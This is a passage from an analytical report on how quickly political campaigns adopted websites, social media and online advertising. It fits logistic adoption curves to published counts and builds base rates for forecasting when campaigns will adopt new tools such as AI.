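| Facebook | November 2010 | Major-party candidates in 112 competitive House districts | 99% |
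| Facebook | 2012 | Major-party candidates for Congress | 95% |
| YouTube | November 2010 | Major-party candidates in 112 competitive House districts | 97% |
| Twitter | January 2010 | Sitting House members | 33% |
| Twitter | November 2010 | Major-party candidates in 112 competitive House districts | 91% |
| Twitter | Autumn 2011 | Sitting members of Congress | 83% |
| Twitter | 2012 | Major-party candidates for Congress | 90% |

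By 2012, 97 percent of major-party candidates for Congress also had a website.

The Twitter rows describe different groups of people, so they don't show that use nearly tripled in ten months and then fell. In January 2010, 145 of the 435 House members had an account, including 54.5 percent of the Republicans and 18.7 percent of the Democrats. Candidates in close races that autumn had more reason to try everything, and many were not members. The two counts of sitting members are the most comparable, and they show that use passed 50 percent sometime between January 2010 and autumn 2011, roughly three and a half to five years after Twitter's launch.

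Facebook spread faster. At the end of October 2008, Williams and Gulati found pages for 588 of 814 major-party House candidates, so a majority had adopted it within 25 months of its opening to the public. However, in their 2010 paper on Twitter, they put the 2008 Facebook rate at 49.8 percent of all House candidates, which would mean it didn't reach a majority until after the election. Minor-party candidates might explain some of the difference, but not the gap among incumbents, whose rate is 48.0 percent in the 2010 paper and 93.2 percent in the earlier one. The earlier figures are safer to use because they rest on a published count that is consistent with the breakdowns by party and by type of candidate.

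Gulati and Williams's finding that challengers tended to adopt Facebook early comes from a statistical model of three elections that also included money and competition as factors. In the 2008 breakdown, only 48.9 percent of challengers had a page, little more than half the rate among incumbents. Challengers usually have less money than incumbents, so they could well be quicker to adopt than incumbents with similar funds and still lag behind in a simple count.

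Adoption counts can also be higher because they define adoption loosely. *Congress 2.0*, a study of how lawmakers use social media, reports that by mid-2011 all but two of the 114 new senators and representatives had official channels on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube. That count would include a member whose only channel was a neglected YouTube account. When Williams and Gulati checked House members for all three services in early 2010, almost a quarter had adopted all three, almost half had two, and about a quarter had only one.

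The last few percent of campaigns may never adopt a new technology. *Social Media and Campaign 2012* (Gulati and Williams, 2013) found that candidates who still had no Facebook presence were more often poorly financed or in uncompetitive races. Some of these campaigns may barely have existed as organizations.

Many campaigns and politicians made little use of their early accounts. Staff from more than 50 campaigns spoke to Williams and Gulati in late 2008, and many said they couldn't keep up with regular posting or didn't have enough new material. One described Facebook as "a very minimal aspect of campaigns now". House members had sent 42,005 tweets by the end of January 2010, but Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, had sent 5,133 of them, about an eighth. The median member with an account had sent 175.

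### Accounts without audiences

Nielsen and Vaccari wanted to know whether social media had given politicians a way to speak directly to large numbers of voters, so they measured candidates' audiences as well as counting their accounts. They chose races in which candidates had the money and the motive to try. In mid-August 2010 they compared four published sets of race ratings and kept every House district rated as a toss-up or as leaning toward a party in at least one set. They then recorded each candidate's following in early September, in early October and just before the polls closed in November.

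| Platform | Candidates using it, of 224 | Median audience in November | 95% of users had fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 222 | 1,806 supporters | 7,000 |
| Twitter | 203 | 365 followers | 3,500 |
| YouTube | 217 | 2,198 video views in a month | 19,000 |
| Website | 224 | 1,516 visitors in a month | 6,000 |

The average district had about 700,000 residents, and a candidate could expect to need at least 100,000 votes. Even if all of the median candidate's Facebook supporters lived in the district and voted, they would have supplied less than 2 percent of the votes needed. Nielsen and Vaccari's example of a typical candidate is Steve Kagen, a Wisconsin Democrat who used all four platforms and had 1,633 Facebook supporters and 88 Twitter followers.

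A few candidates did attract large audiences. Michele Bachmann, a Minnesota Republican who often appeared on cable news, had 139,203 Facebook supporters, and only five other candidates had more than 10,000. Nielsen and Vaccari measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Calculated separately for each party, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 for Facebook supporters and from 0.68 to 0.74 for YouTube views, compared with about 0.38 for American incomes.

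Most candidates gained few Facebook supporters over two months of campaigning. Among the 199 who were on Facebook throughout, total supporters grew by 30 percent, but Bachmann and one other Republican accounted for half of the growth. The median candidate gained 300. Dan Benishek, a Michigan Republican, fell from 22,209 supporters to 1,382 because most of his supporters didn't follow him to a new page.

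Surveys of voters may not show how concentrated attention on social media was. The Pew Research Center (2011) found that 7 percent of online adults had friended or followed a candidate or political group during the 2010 campaign. That is millions of people, but if most of them followed Barack Obama, Sarah Palin or another celebrity, a House candidate in a close race gained almost nothing.

Nielsen and Vaccari explain the small audiences by distinguishing push media from pull media. A campaign pushes a television spot or a letter at people whether or not they want it, but a Facebook page in 2010 mostly reached people who had chosen to follow it, and most voters are not interested enough in a House candidate to do that. Low use of social networks can't be the main reason, since about 45 percent of American adults were on one.

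Follower counts miss some of a candidate's influence. An aide to Representative Jason Chaffetz of Utah told Williams and Gulati that many of his Twitter followers were reporters, who sometimes put his tweets into their stories, so a tweet with 300 readers could reach a newspaper's whole audience. Nielsen and Vaccari expected social media to matter more through such indirect routes, and through changes in how campaigns were organized, than through direct contact with voters. Their figures cover only one election, but they show that nearly every serious candidate can adopt a tool while very few reach many voters with it.

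Campaigns later took up peer-to-peer texting, in which software prepares a message for each person on a list and a volunteer or staff member presses send every time. In *The Decade Digital Politics Came of Age*, a review of the 2010s in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, the consultant Colin Delany described these texts as a barrage aimed at priority voters. No one seems to have published a count of the campaigns that used them, so texting has no adoption curve to compare with the others.

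### Online advertising in Britain

Opening a social media account is free, but buying online advertising leaves a campaign less money for other things. The share of the budget spent online is therefore a good measure of depth of use, if the total stays comparable from one election to the next.

British campaigns appear to have moved to digital advertising very quickly. Digital channels took less than 1 percent of the advertising spending that campaigners reported to the Electoral Commission, the campaign spending regulator, in 2011 and almost 43 percent in 2017, according to *Voters need to know who is behind the election adverts* by Tom Hawthorn, the Commission's head of policy. Quartz gives the Commission's figure for 2014 as less than 2 percent, so nearly all of the rise came between 2014 and 2017.

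These percentages come from very different campaigns. According to the Commission's notes, reproduced in Statista's *Digital advertising as a percentage of total advertising spend by campaigners* (2018), the 2011 figure combines elections to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies with a referendum on the voting system. The 2014 figure comes from the Scottish independence referendum, and the 2017 figure includes a UK general election. Some of the increase may therefore reflect who was campaigning. The Commission also counted only the best-known digital platforms, so the true shares were probably somewhat higher.

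Researchers for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that studies democracy, classified 13,202 invoices from the 2019 UK general election and found that more than half of advertising spending went to social media ads. Yet the parties still spent just under half of their total budgets, £21.5 million, on campaign materials, mainly printing and distributing leaflets, which the spending returns list separately from advertising. According to Transparency International UK, the share of party spending that went on such literature rose from about 10 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2019, while online advertising was also growing.

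British law also bars parties from buying television commercials, so online ads there competed for money with billboards and newspapers, whereas in the United States they competed with television.

### Online advertising in the United States

American estimates differ far more, partly because no agency publishes an official share.

| Election | Whose spending | Online share |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All political advertisers | 2–3% |
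| 2016 | Trump, Sanders and Clinton campaigns | Over 40%, 25% and 6% |
| 2018 | All political advertisers | About 20% (doubtful) |
| 2018 | Senate campaigns | Under 10% |
| 2020 | All political advertisers | 18% |
| 2024 | Harris and Trump campaigns, television, radio, Meta and Google only | 42% and 22% |

The overall figures for 2016 and 2020 come from the Cato Institute, and the 2016 figures for individual campaigns come from a consulting firm that Quartz cites. Donald Trump's campaign was spending heavily online in 2016, when American political advertisers as a group had hardly begun spending there.

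Dommett and colleagues (2019) quote the 20 percent figure for 2018 from the press ($1.8 billion out of $8.9 billion), but it is hard to reconcile with later spending. Tech for Campaigns, which runs digital advertising for Democratic candidates, calculates in its *2020 Political Digital Advertising Report* that digital ad spending grew 4.6 times between 2018 and 2020. That growth would have taken $1.8 billion to more than $8 billion, about five times the Cato Institute's figure for 2020. Tech for Campaigns also reports that total federal election spending grew 2.4 times, so the online share roughly doubled. Since that share was still below 20 percent in 2020, it can't have been much above 10 percent in 2018. The same organization's single-digit estimate for Senate campaigns in 2018 fits this better.

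Official filings confirm that the growth was large, though they don't settle the shares. Sheingate, Scharf and Delahanty (2022), in *Digital Advertising in U.S. Federal Elections, 2004-2020*, trained a program to sort more than 13 million expenditure records from the Federal Election Commission. They found that digital spending rose from $43 million in the 2004 cycle to $2.4 billion in 2020, which they call a watershed. Their 2020 total is higher than the Cato Institute's $1.6 billion, perhaps because it includes digital services as well as ads.

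Since 2020 the trend has been less clear. *Digital Advertising in the 2022 Midterms* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2023) found that Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Google took a smaller share of media spending in federal races in 2022 than in 2020. Some decline was to be expected, because presidential campaigns spend the most online and a midterm has no presidential race. But Trump's spending on the two platforms also fell, from $276 million in 2020 to $89 million in 2024, while he relied more on live television. These totals leave out ads on streaming services such as Hulu, so a campaign that moved money there from YouTube would appear to have cut its online spending.

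Below the presidential level, most campaigns still buy very little online advertising. *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024* (Fowler, Floyd and colleagues, 2025) adds up what congressional candidates spent from early September to election day. The median candidate spent $5,400 on Meta and $3,350 on Google in 2024, compared with $7,851 and $1,600 in 2022. Because the 2022 medians were above zero, more than half of these candidates must have been buying online ads by then. The earlier spending figures are totals, so they can't show when the share first passed half.

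Campaigns still spent more on television and radio than on online ads in nearly all the Senate races and competitive House races. Colin Allred, the Texas Democrat who spent more on Meta and Google than any other Senate candidate, spent about $10 million on them in the last two months of the 2024 campaign and over $24 million on television and radio. Derek Tran, a Democrat running for the House in California, was a rare exception, spending $1.4 million on Meta and Google and $125,000 on television. Online ads usually cost less per view, so these figures probably understate the online share of the ads voters saw.

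Part of this money went to fundraising and turnout rather than persuasion. From September 2024 to election day, Kamala Harris's campaign spent 41 percent of its Meta budget on fundraising. Trump's campaign spent 38 percent on fundraising, 49 percent on getting supporters to vote and only 13 percent on persuasion. On YouTube, each campaign spent at least 90 percent of its video budget on persuasion. An estimate of how much persuasion voters saw based on total online spending would therefore be too high, and more so for Meta than for YouTube.

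People in the business had trouble predicting how fast online advertising would grow. Around the beginning of 2020, Delany thought the average campaign might spend more on digital advertising that year than in 2016 or 2018, but doubted that its share of spending would rise much. Then the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most door-knocking and rallies, and the online share of political spending roughly doubled from its 2018 level.

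## Turning the timelines into base rates

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that forecasters rely too much on the details of the case at hand and too little on how similar cases turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg later turned their advice into a method for estimating the cost of roads and railways. The planner takes a class of finished projects, looks at how far each ran over budget, and starts the new estimate from that distribution. The same method works for campaign technology, with adoption lag in place of cost overrun. But Flyvbjerg had more than 200 finished projects, while the history of campaign technology includes only about ten tools, several of them without usable dates.

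| Tool | Start date | First use | Majority use | Lag to majority use | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television spots | 1948 | 1952 | 1952 | 4 years | Major-party presidential nominees |
| Broadcast advertising | 1948 | Unknown | By 1990 | At most 42 years | House incumbents |
| Direct-mail fundraising | No clear date | By 1952 | Unknown | Unknown | Campaigns and advocacy groups |
| Computer models of voters | Mid-1950s | 1960 | Unknown | Unknown | Parties and presidential campaigns |
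| Randomized turnout tests | 1920s | 2000 | Unknown | Unknown | Political organizations of any kind |
| National voter databases | No clear date | About 2002 | Unknown | Unknown | National parties |
| Websites | December 1994 | By 1996 | 1998–2000 | 4–6 years | All House candidates |
| Websites | December 1994 | By 1996 | 1996–1998 | 2–4 years | All Senate candidates |
| YouTube | 2005 | Unknown | By November 2010 | Under 6 years | Major-party candidates in close House races |
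| Facebook | September 2006 | August 2006 | By October 2008 | About 2 years at most | Major-party House candidates |
| Twitter | July 2006 | April 2007 | May 2010 to autumn 2011 | About 4–5 years | Sitting members of Congress |
| Online advertising | No clear date | By 2004 | By 2022 | Unknown | Candidates for Congress |

Most of the lags are ranges, because researchers counted adopters at intervals and adoption passed the halfway point between two counts. An extra count can narrow the range. Chi and Yang (2010), in *Twitter Adoption in Congress*, looked up the date of each House member's first tweet and found that 183 of 438 had posted one by May 24, 2010. That is 42 percent, so the House reached a majority after that date, which raises the shortest possible lag for Twitter from three and a half years to nearly four.

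### The logistic curve

The lag to majority use gives only one date in the course of adoption. To estimate how long the whole process takes, forecasters need the shape of the adoption curve, which they usually assume is an S. The classic evidence comes from hybrid corn seed, which yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed and spread through American farming from the early 1930s. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that its share of corn acreage rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again almost everywhere, and that the numbers of combines and corn pickers on farms had risen in much the same way. He could therefore describe adoption in each region with three numbers: when it began, how fast it went and the share at which it leveled off.

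The logistic function is the simplest formula with this shape:

p(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of organizations using the tool at time t, and L is the ceiling at which that share levels off. The midpoint, m, is the date when the share reaches half of L, which is also when it grows fastest. The speed of adoption is k. While p is small compared with L, the share grows by a factor of about exp(k) each year, so k = 0.7 means it roughly doubles annually. Growth slows toward zero as the share nears L.

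The value of k is hard to picture, so people usually convert it into the 10-to-90 time, which is how long p takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of L. When p is 10 percent of L, the denominator must equal 10, so exp(−k(t − m)) = 9 and t = m − ln(9)/k. When p is 90 percent of L, the denominator must equal 10/9, so exp(−k(t − m)) = 1/9 and t = m + ln(9)/k. The difference is 2 ln(9)/k, or ln(81)/k, which is about 4.39/k. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, uses the same measure and points out that going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes almost exactly as long. A forecaster who knows only that a handful of campaigns have started using a tool can therefore use the 10-to-90 time as a rough estimate of the wait for majority use, if the tool goes on to spread.

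In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Everett Rogers explained the S-curve by imitation. People adopt after seeing others do it, so growth is slow while there are few users to copy and slows again when few people remain to be won over. Campaigns also appear to copy each other. Gulati and Williams found that House candidates were more likely to adopt Facebook early if more of their peers and competitors in the same state had done so, though this did not affect how much they then used it.

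Some adoption happens without imitation. In Frank Bass's 1969 model of product sales, the share F of eventual adopters who have already adopted grows at the rate (a + bF)(1 − F), where b measures copying and a measures other influences, such as advertising or a vendor's sales call. The model reduces to the logistic curve when a = 0, but the slow start disappears when a is large. Facebook's ready-made candidate profiles of 2006 were an influence of the kind a measures, and a logistic curve fitted to such a process will tend to put its beginning too early.

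### Fitting the House websites

The share of House candidates with a website is the best series available, with six counts over ten years. To fit the curve by hand, it helps to rearrange the formula into a straight line:

ln(p / (L − p)) = k(t − m)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of those who have adopted to those who still might. Ordinary least squares fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points, and the slope of the line is k. The fit does not estimate the ceiling, L, which has to be set separately. Suppose first that every candidate would eventually have a website, so that L is 100 percent.

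| Election | Observed share | Log-odds if L = 100% | Fitted share if L = 100% | Fitted share if L = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 16% | −1.66 | 21% | 19% |
| 1998 | 35% | −0.62 | 32% | 33% |
| 2000 | 55% | 0.20 | 46% | 49% |
| 2002 | 61% | 0.45 | 60% | 64% |
| 2004 | 74% | 1.05 | 73% | 74% |
| 2006 | 79% | 1.32 | 83% | 79% |

The average of the six election years is 2001, so they lie −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 years from it. Multiplying each distance by that year's log-odds and adding the results gives 20.16, and the squared distances add up to 70. The slope, k, is therefore 20.16/70, or about 0.29 a year, which makes the 10-to-90 time about 15 years.

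With L at 85 percent, the same steps give k = 0.39 and a 10-to-90 time of about 11 years. The data are the same, but the higher ceiling assumes that candidates without a site would eventually put one up, while the lower ceiling assumes they never would. The lower ceiling also fits the data better, particularly in 2000 and 2006.

Separating minor-party from major-party candidates gives a rough check on which ceiling is right. About a quarter of the candidates in 2006 came from minor parties, and 57 percent of these minor-party candidates had a website. By 2012, 97 percent of major-party candidates for Congress had one. If the minor-party rate had stayed the same, the rate for all candidates would have levelled off at about 87 percent, close to the lower ceiling. A ceiling near 100 percent is clearly better for major-party candidates alone, but a forecaster would need their yearly figures to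 fit it.

Even with the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, six points give only a rough estimate of the 10-to-90 time. If we treat the gaps between the line and the points as random noise, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 11 to 23 years.

The fitted curve is badly misleading for the Senate. Senate candidates were ahead of House candidates in every election from 1996 to 2006, yet the same calculation gives them a 10-to-90 time of about 26 years and puts the 10 percent mark around 1984, a decade before Netscape's first browser. By the first count in 1996, 49 percent already had a website and the steep part of the curve was over, so the least-squares fit extends the long flat stretch that followed back in time. For the Senate, the lag of two to four years in the comparative table is a much better summary than any fitted speed.

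### Facebook, with two points

Williams and Gulati report that 13 percent of House candidates activated their Facebook profile in 2006 and that 72.4 percent had a page in 2008. The log-odds rose by 2.87 in two years, from −1.90 to 0.96, so k is 1.43 per year and adoption would take about three years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The Senate figures, 32 percent and 89.6 percent, also give about three years.

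The agreement is encouraging, but neither result comes with an error estimate. Once the ceiling is fixed, the curve has two unknowns, which two points determine exactly, so it fits both points whether or not adoption was logistic. The figure is very sensitive to changing or adding a point.

| House counts used, with L = 100% | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|
| 13% in 2006 and 72.4% in 2008 | 3.1 years |
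| 13% in 2006 and 49.8% in 2008 (the lower of two published counts) | 4.6 years |
| 13%, 72.4%, and 99% in 2010 (close races only) | 2.7 years |
| 13%, 72.4%, and 95% in 2012 (House and Senate candidates together) | 5.8 years |

The last two rows differ by a factor of two because log-odds stretch the scale near the ceiling, so the step from 95 to 99 percent counts for as much as the step from 50 to 84 percent. If a few candidates were never going to join, 95 percent may have been the ceiling in 2012, and the fit makes adoption look slow when it had already finished. Gulati and Williams found that the holdouts that year were older and more often challengers or candidates for open seats, which suggests they were more likely to be permanent holdouts than late adopters.

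The definition of adoption also changed between the first two counts, from taking over a ready-made profile to creating a page. A forecaster can safely conclude from the Facebook counts only that the main rise took between two and a half and six years, probably nearer three. Facebook adoption still rose much faster than website adoption.

### Unfinished curves

Adoption curves are least informative early on, when forecasters usually need them most. In November 2000 a researcher would have had three House website counts, of 16, 35 and 55 percent. A curve fitted to those counts with a ceiling of 100 percent rises from 10 to 90 percent in nine and a half years and predicts 95 percent for 2006. The actual figure was 79 percent.

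More careful arithmetic would not have helped much, because while p is small the logistic formula is almost the same as the exponential L × exp(k(t − m)). A tool that will reach 100 percent with a late midpoint and one that will reach 40 percent with an earlier midpoint have nearly the same adoption curve at first. Griliches could fit ceilings to corn because most regions had already reached theirs by 1959. The ceilings ranged from nearly 100 percent in the Corn Belt to 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. He also warned that better seed would raise a region's ceiling, and software improves faster than seed.

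Ad spending follows the same rule. Online ads took 2 to 3 percent of American political ad spending in 2016 and 18 percent in 2020. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, passes 50 percent in about 2023 and reaches 65 percent by the 2024 election. But in 2024 Harris's campaign put 42 percent of its television, radio, Meta and Google spending online, and Trump's put 22 percent. The pandemic had inflated the 2020 share, and nobody could have estimated the ceiling from it.

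### Elections every two years

Candidates' campaigns mostly change their tools between elections. An aide to Representative Ginny Brown-Waite of Florida told Williams and Gulati in 2008 that the campaign wasn't ready for Facebook and was watching what others did so it could make changes next time. Adoption by such campaigns therefore happens in steps, and drawing a smooth curve through the steps can make the data look more precise than they are.

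The calendar also distorts the lags. Netscape released its browser in December 1994, a month after the midterms, so no general-election campaign for Congress could show up in a count for almost two years. Facebook opened to the public six weeks before the 2006 election. If the lag is counted in elections instead of years, Facebook had its majority at the second general election after its start date and House websites had theirs at the third. That is a much smaller difference than two years against six. (ChatGPT, which appeared three weeks after the 2022 midterms, had Netscape's sort of calendar.)

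Officeholders can adopt a technology between elections. Chi and Yang counted days from Barack Obama's first tweet, on April 29, 2007, and found that House members who adopted Twitter first tweeted an average of 695 days later, in late March 2009, when no election was near. A forecaster with counts only from November 2008 and November 2010 would have missed this timing and might have attributed the whole change to the 2010 campaign.

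In Grubler's account, cars replaced horses on American roads with a 10-to-90 time of 12 years, and catalytic converters later spread through the car fleet in the same time. He thinks the times match because working horses and cars both last about ten to twelve years, so owners had to choose a replacement at about the same intervals. For a campaign, the equivalent interval is the election cycle, which is two years, or six in the Senate.

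### Mixed populations

Combining figures from different groups can make adoption look faster than it was, as happens with Twitter. In January 2010, 33 percent of House members had an account, and that November 91 percent of candidates in close House races did. A curve through those two points has a 10-to-90 time of about one year. If the second point is instead the 83 percent of sitting members that the Congressional Research Service reported for autumn 2011, the time is a little over three years. Even that figure reflects turnover as well as existing members joining Twitter, because the 2010 election replaced many members with newcomers who had just run modern campaigns.

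Combining groups that adopt at different times can also make adoption look slower than it was in any of them. In a hypothetical field, half of the campaigns are well funded and half are poor. Each half has a 10-to-90 time of three years, but the poor half starts eight years later. The combined share reaches 10 percent when a fifth of the rich campaigns have adopted, and 90 percent almost ten years later, when four fifths of the poor ones have. A forecaster who saw only the total would conclude that adoption took about a decade, although it took about three years within each half. The House website series probably has some of this distortion, since it combines incumbents with minor-party candidates who may have had no staff.

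### Tools that campaigns dropped

Every tool in the comparative table lasted long enough or mattered enough for someone to write its history. Grubler writes that a realistic history of innovation "would consist mostly of nonstarters." His example is the smoke-spark arrester, meant to stop steam locomotives from setting fire to forests and towns. American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on it in the nineteenth century, and none solved the problem. The problem ended when diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

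Some of the technologies that campaigns adopted did not last. MySpace was still the second most popular social network in the United States in 2010, ahead of Twitter, and Chi and Yang recorded which House members used it. Nielsen and Vaccari left it out of their study of that year's candidates because it was declining. That made sense for their purpose, but it means their figures of 91 to 100 percent cover only platforms that were not declining. Facebook's "US Politics" section, which had ready-made profiles, lasted for one election before the company abandoned the design. Simulmatics had a political client for its computer model within about a year of the firm's founding, but it was bankrupt by 1970.

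Campaign staff at the time could see social networks replacing one another. An aide who worked for Parker Griffith in Alabama in 2008 listed Six Degrees, Friendster, MySpace and then Facebook for Williams and Gulati, and said he couldn't tell whether Facebook would last.

The resulting error can be larger than it seems. Suppose campaigns try ten tools. Four reach majority use, after two, three, four and six years, and the other six fade away. A historian who studies only the four survivors will report a median lag of three and a half years. But a forecaster looking at any one of the ten tools in advance should put its chance of reaching majority use within six years at 40 percent. A base rate for adoption therefore needs both the chance that a tool catches on and the lag if it does. The historical record gives a fair idea of the lag but almost no idea of the chance, because nobody has kept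 a list of everything campaigns tried.

This bias matters less for first use, which still counts even if the tool later goes out of fashion. Simulmatics, for example, counts as a first use in 1960.

### How few cases there are

Counts for four tools (websites, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter) place majority use within six years of the start date. If a fifth tool is comparable and we know nothing else about it, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from fastest to slowest among the five. The chance that it falls outside the range set by the first four is therefore two in five. With n past cases the chance is 2/(n + 1), so it takes 19 past cases to have a 90% chance that the next one falls within the observed range.

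That calculation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the cases are independent. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all appeared within about two years of one another, and the same digital directors adopted them during the wave of enthusiasm over Obama's 2008 campaign. Together they are perhaps not much more than one independent case.

Adding cases from outside politics makes the sample larger but less relevant. Grubler collected 265 processes of technological, economic and social change in the United States, from canals to literacy. Their 10-to-90 times average 41 years with a standard deviation of 42, and the most common are between 15 and 30 years. The spread is so wide that the average is of little use for forecasting. The sample does show that the campaign figures, about three years for Facebook and 11 to 15 for websites, are fast by general standards,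 though Grubler thinks it includes too few brief fashions, which are harder to document.

Private firms might be a closer comparison for campaigns. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, found that all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing generally took more than ten years to begin using an important new technique. Adoption by every major firm is a stricter test than adoption by a majority, and the techniques included coke ovens and mining machines. Almost all major-party candidates for Congress were on Facebook six years after it opened, but an account is free, so they did not have to recoup an investment as a firm does with a rolling mill.

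### Choosing the reference class

The forecast depends more on which past cases are included than on any detail of the fitting. In the next table, deep use means that a tool accounts for at least a quarter of the relevant spending across the field, a threshold chosen mainly because it can be measured with the surviving figures.

| Reference class | First use | Majority use | Deep use |
|---|---|---|---|
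| All tools | Five of six dated tools within about 5 years; one after about 75 | 2–6 years for tools with good counts; decades or unknown for the rest | About 20 years or more |
| Cheap, public-facing tools | Within 2 years | 2–6 years | No usable series |
| Tools that need data and specialists | About 5 to 75 years | No dated case; probably over 40 years for voter models in presidential campaigns | Over 50 years for the first clear example |

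Cheap, public-facing tools are websites and social media accounts, which a campaign can set up in an afternoon without anyone's permission. These tools have the best data, partly because rivals, reporters and donors can all see who has them, so the neat range of two to six years may partly reflect what is easy to observe.

For tools that need data and specialists, the hardest part of measuring adoption time is choosing the start date. Counting from the mid-1950s, voter modelling took well over half a century to reach deep use, in Obama's 2012 campaign. But for most of that time, campaigns had no computerized voter lists to apply a model to. Counting from 2006, the federal deadline for states to have such lists, it took only six years. A forecaster who puts a new tool in this class should ask whether the data and staff already exist, because the half-century figure doesn't apply if they do.

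Television belongs to neither of the narrower classes because it was public-facing but expensive. Presidential nominees adopted it with a four-year lag, while the lag for House campaigns is unknown and possibly very long.

### The ranges

For first use, the best starting range is zero to two years after a tool reaches ordinary buyers, if the tool is cheap and needs no special data. For expensive or specialized tools, four to five years is a reasonable guess, though some may take much longer. First use has the firmest support of the three thresholds because it takes only one organization and because tools that later failed still count. The dates are also upper limits, since some campaign may have tried a tool earlier without telling anyone.

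Cheap, public-facing tools took two to six years, or two to three general elections, to reach majority use. Given the reasoning about small samples, a forecaster should put the chance that the next such tool falls in that range at about 60 percent, and only if the tool catches on. Nobody has a usable figure for specialized tools. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of over ten years, unless the inputs are already in place.

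Deep use across a whole field took about 20 years in the clearest case. Broadcasting reached roughly a quarter of all political spending in 1968, including production and promotion, but the average House campaign didn't reach that share until about 1992. Online ads were still less than a fifth of American political advertising in 2020, 25 years after the consumer web began. Single organizations can move far sooner, as the national party committees did with broadcasting in 1952 and Trump's campaign did with online ads in 2016. So the first organizations reach deep use in perhaps one to three election cycles, but the whole field takes much longer.

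Organizations also take time to use a technology extensively after they first adopt it. Griliches reproduces data showing that Iowa farmers planted only a small part of their corn land with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. Only very late adopters started with a larger share. Mansfield treats the spread of a technique within a firm as a separate process with its own speed, and finds that firms that started late tended to catch up faster.

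Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a new tool will reach majority use among House campaigns within six years. If the tool certainly belongs with websites and social media and certainly catches on, the small-sample rule gives an 80 percent chance (four in five) that it will be no slower than the slowest of the four tools in that group. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it belongs instead with the tools that need a lot of data, which would take longer, the forecast falls to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. If there is also a one-in-four chance that campaigns try the tool and drop it, the forecast falls to 42 percent. The 30 percent and the one in four are both invented, and together they cut the forecast almost in half.

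## What speeds adoption up and what slows it down

Most campaigns took between two and six years to adopt cheap, public-facing tools, and some started years before others. To judge where AI belongs in that range, a forecaster needs to know what makes a campaign move early. Political scientists have mostly compared candidates who had a tool by some date with those who did not. These comparisons are much better at showing which campaigns went first than why, because a candidate with money usually also has professional staff, a familiar name and a race that donors think worth funding.

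### Money, close races and newcomers

Money is the most consistent predictor of early adoption, even for free tools. Williams and Gulati found that it helped predict which House members were on Twitter, as they had earlier found for Facebook and YouTube. They think well-funded candidates have better access to consultants, who introduce them to new tools, and that the winners keep using those tools in Congress. If so, money mattered because it paid for people who knew the tools.

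The prediction is weak, though. Besides money, the Twitter model included party, vote share, age, influence in Congress and the make-up of the district, and it classified 73.8 percent of members correctly, compared with 68.8 percent for simply guessing that nobody had an account. In their earlier work on Facebook and YouTube, Williams and Gulati found that early adoption often depended on a candidate, a relative or a staff member who happened to be keen on technology, an interest that doesn't show up in spending reports.

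A close race gives candidates a reason to try anything that might win a few more votes, and competition made them more likely to adopt Facebook and YouTube in 2008. But House members' margins in the last election had almost no effect on whether they were on Twitter in January 2010, ten months before the next election. A close race therefore seems to speed up adoption during the campaign and to have less effect once the winner is in office.

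The evidence on whether challengers adopt new technology sooner than incumbents is mixed. In the early years of campaign websites, challengers were more likely than incumbents to have one. But Gulati and Williams found more challengers than incumbents among the last candidates not using Facebook in 2012. Both results make sense, because challengers have more to gain from a cheap new channel and fewer established ways of reaching voters, but they also make up nearly all of the candidates with no money and no chance of winning.

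The Twitter data provide some further evidence that newcomers adopt early. Williams and Gulati's regression leaves out 95 members, whom they describe as newly elected, because those members had no influence score. Forty of the 95 (42 percent) had a Twitter account, compared with 105 of the other 340 (31 percent), so the regression excluded the group more likely to have adopted. Esterling, Lazer and Neblo (2009), in *Explaining the Diffusion of Web-Based Communication Technology among Congressional Offices*, similarly note that long-serving members used their official websites less effectively. They suggest that these members had safer seats and already had ways of communicating with constituents.

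### Learning from other politicians

Chi and Yang tried to measure how much one politician's success on Twitter sped up adoption by others. In their model, a politician who doesn't know how useful Twitter is can join now or wait. By waiting, the politician may learn from another colleague's results but delays any benefit. Good results so far raise the expected benefit, so the politician has more to lose by waiting and joins sooner. The effect should be smaller for someone who already knows roughly how useful social media is, because one more result barely changes their estimate.

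To test this, they ranked the 183 House members who had joined Twitter by May 2010 by the date of their first tweet. For each member, they averaged the followers per tweet of everyone who had joined earlier. When that average was eight higher (one standard deviation), members joined about 112 days sooner, or about a sixth of the average wait. Success in the other party mattered about as much as success in the member's own. The effect was about 20 days smaller for members already on Facebook, as the model predicts.

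The 112-day effect shrank to about 3 days under a stricter test, though it remained statistically significant. Members who joined in the same week had read the same newspapers, and many joined around January 2009, when new congressional staff were starting work. To account for these shared influences, Chi and Yang let each member's unexplained delay depend on the delay of the member who joined just before.

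Chi and Yang's measure of success is also a problem, because it uses follower counts from May 2010, which a member deciding in 2008 could not have seen. The first member to join, Eric Cantor, had about 105 followers per tweet, while the typical member had about 13, so the average for earlier adopters started near 105 and fell as ordinary members joined. Cantor alone would have raised the average among the eleventh member's predecessors by about 9, and among the fifty-first's by about 2. Early joining would therefore have gone with a high average among predecessors even if nobody had looked at anyone else's results. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chi and Yang still found an effect when they kept only members with at least 50 predecessors.

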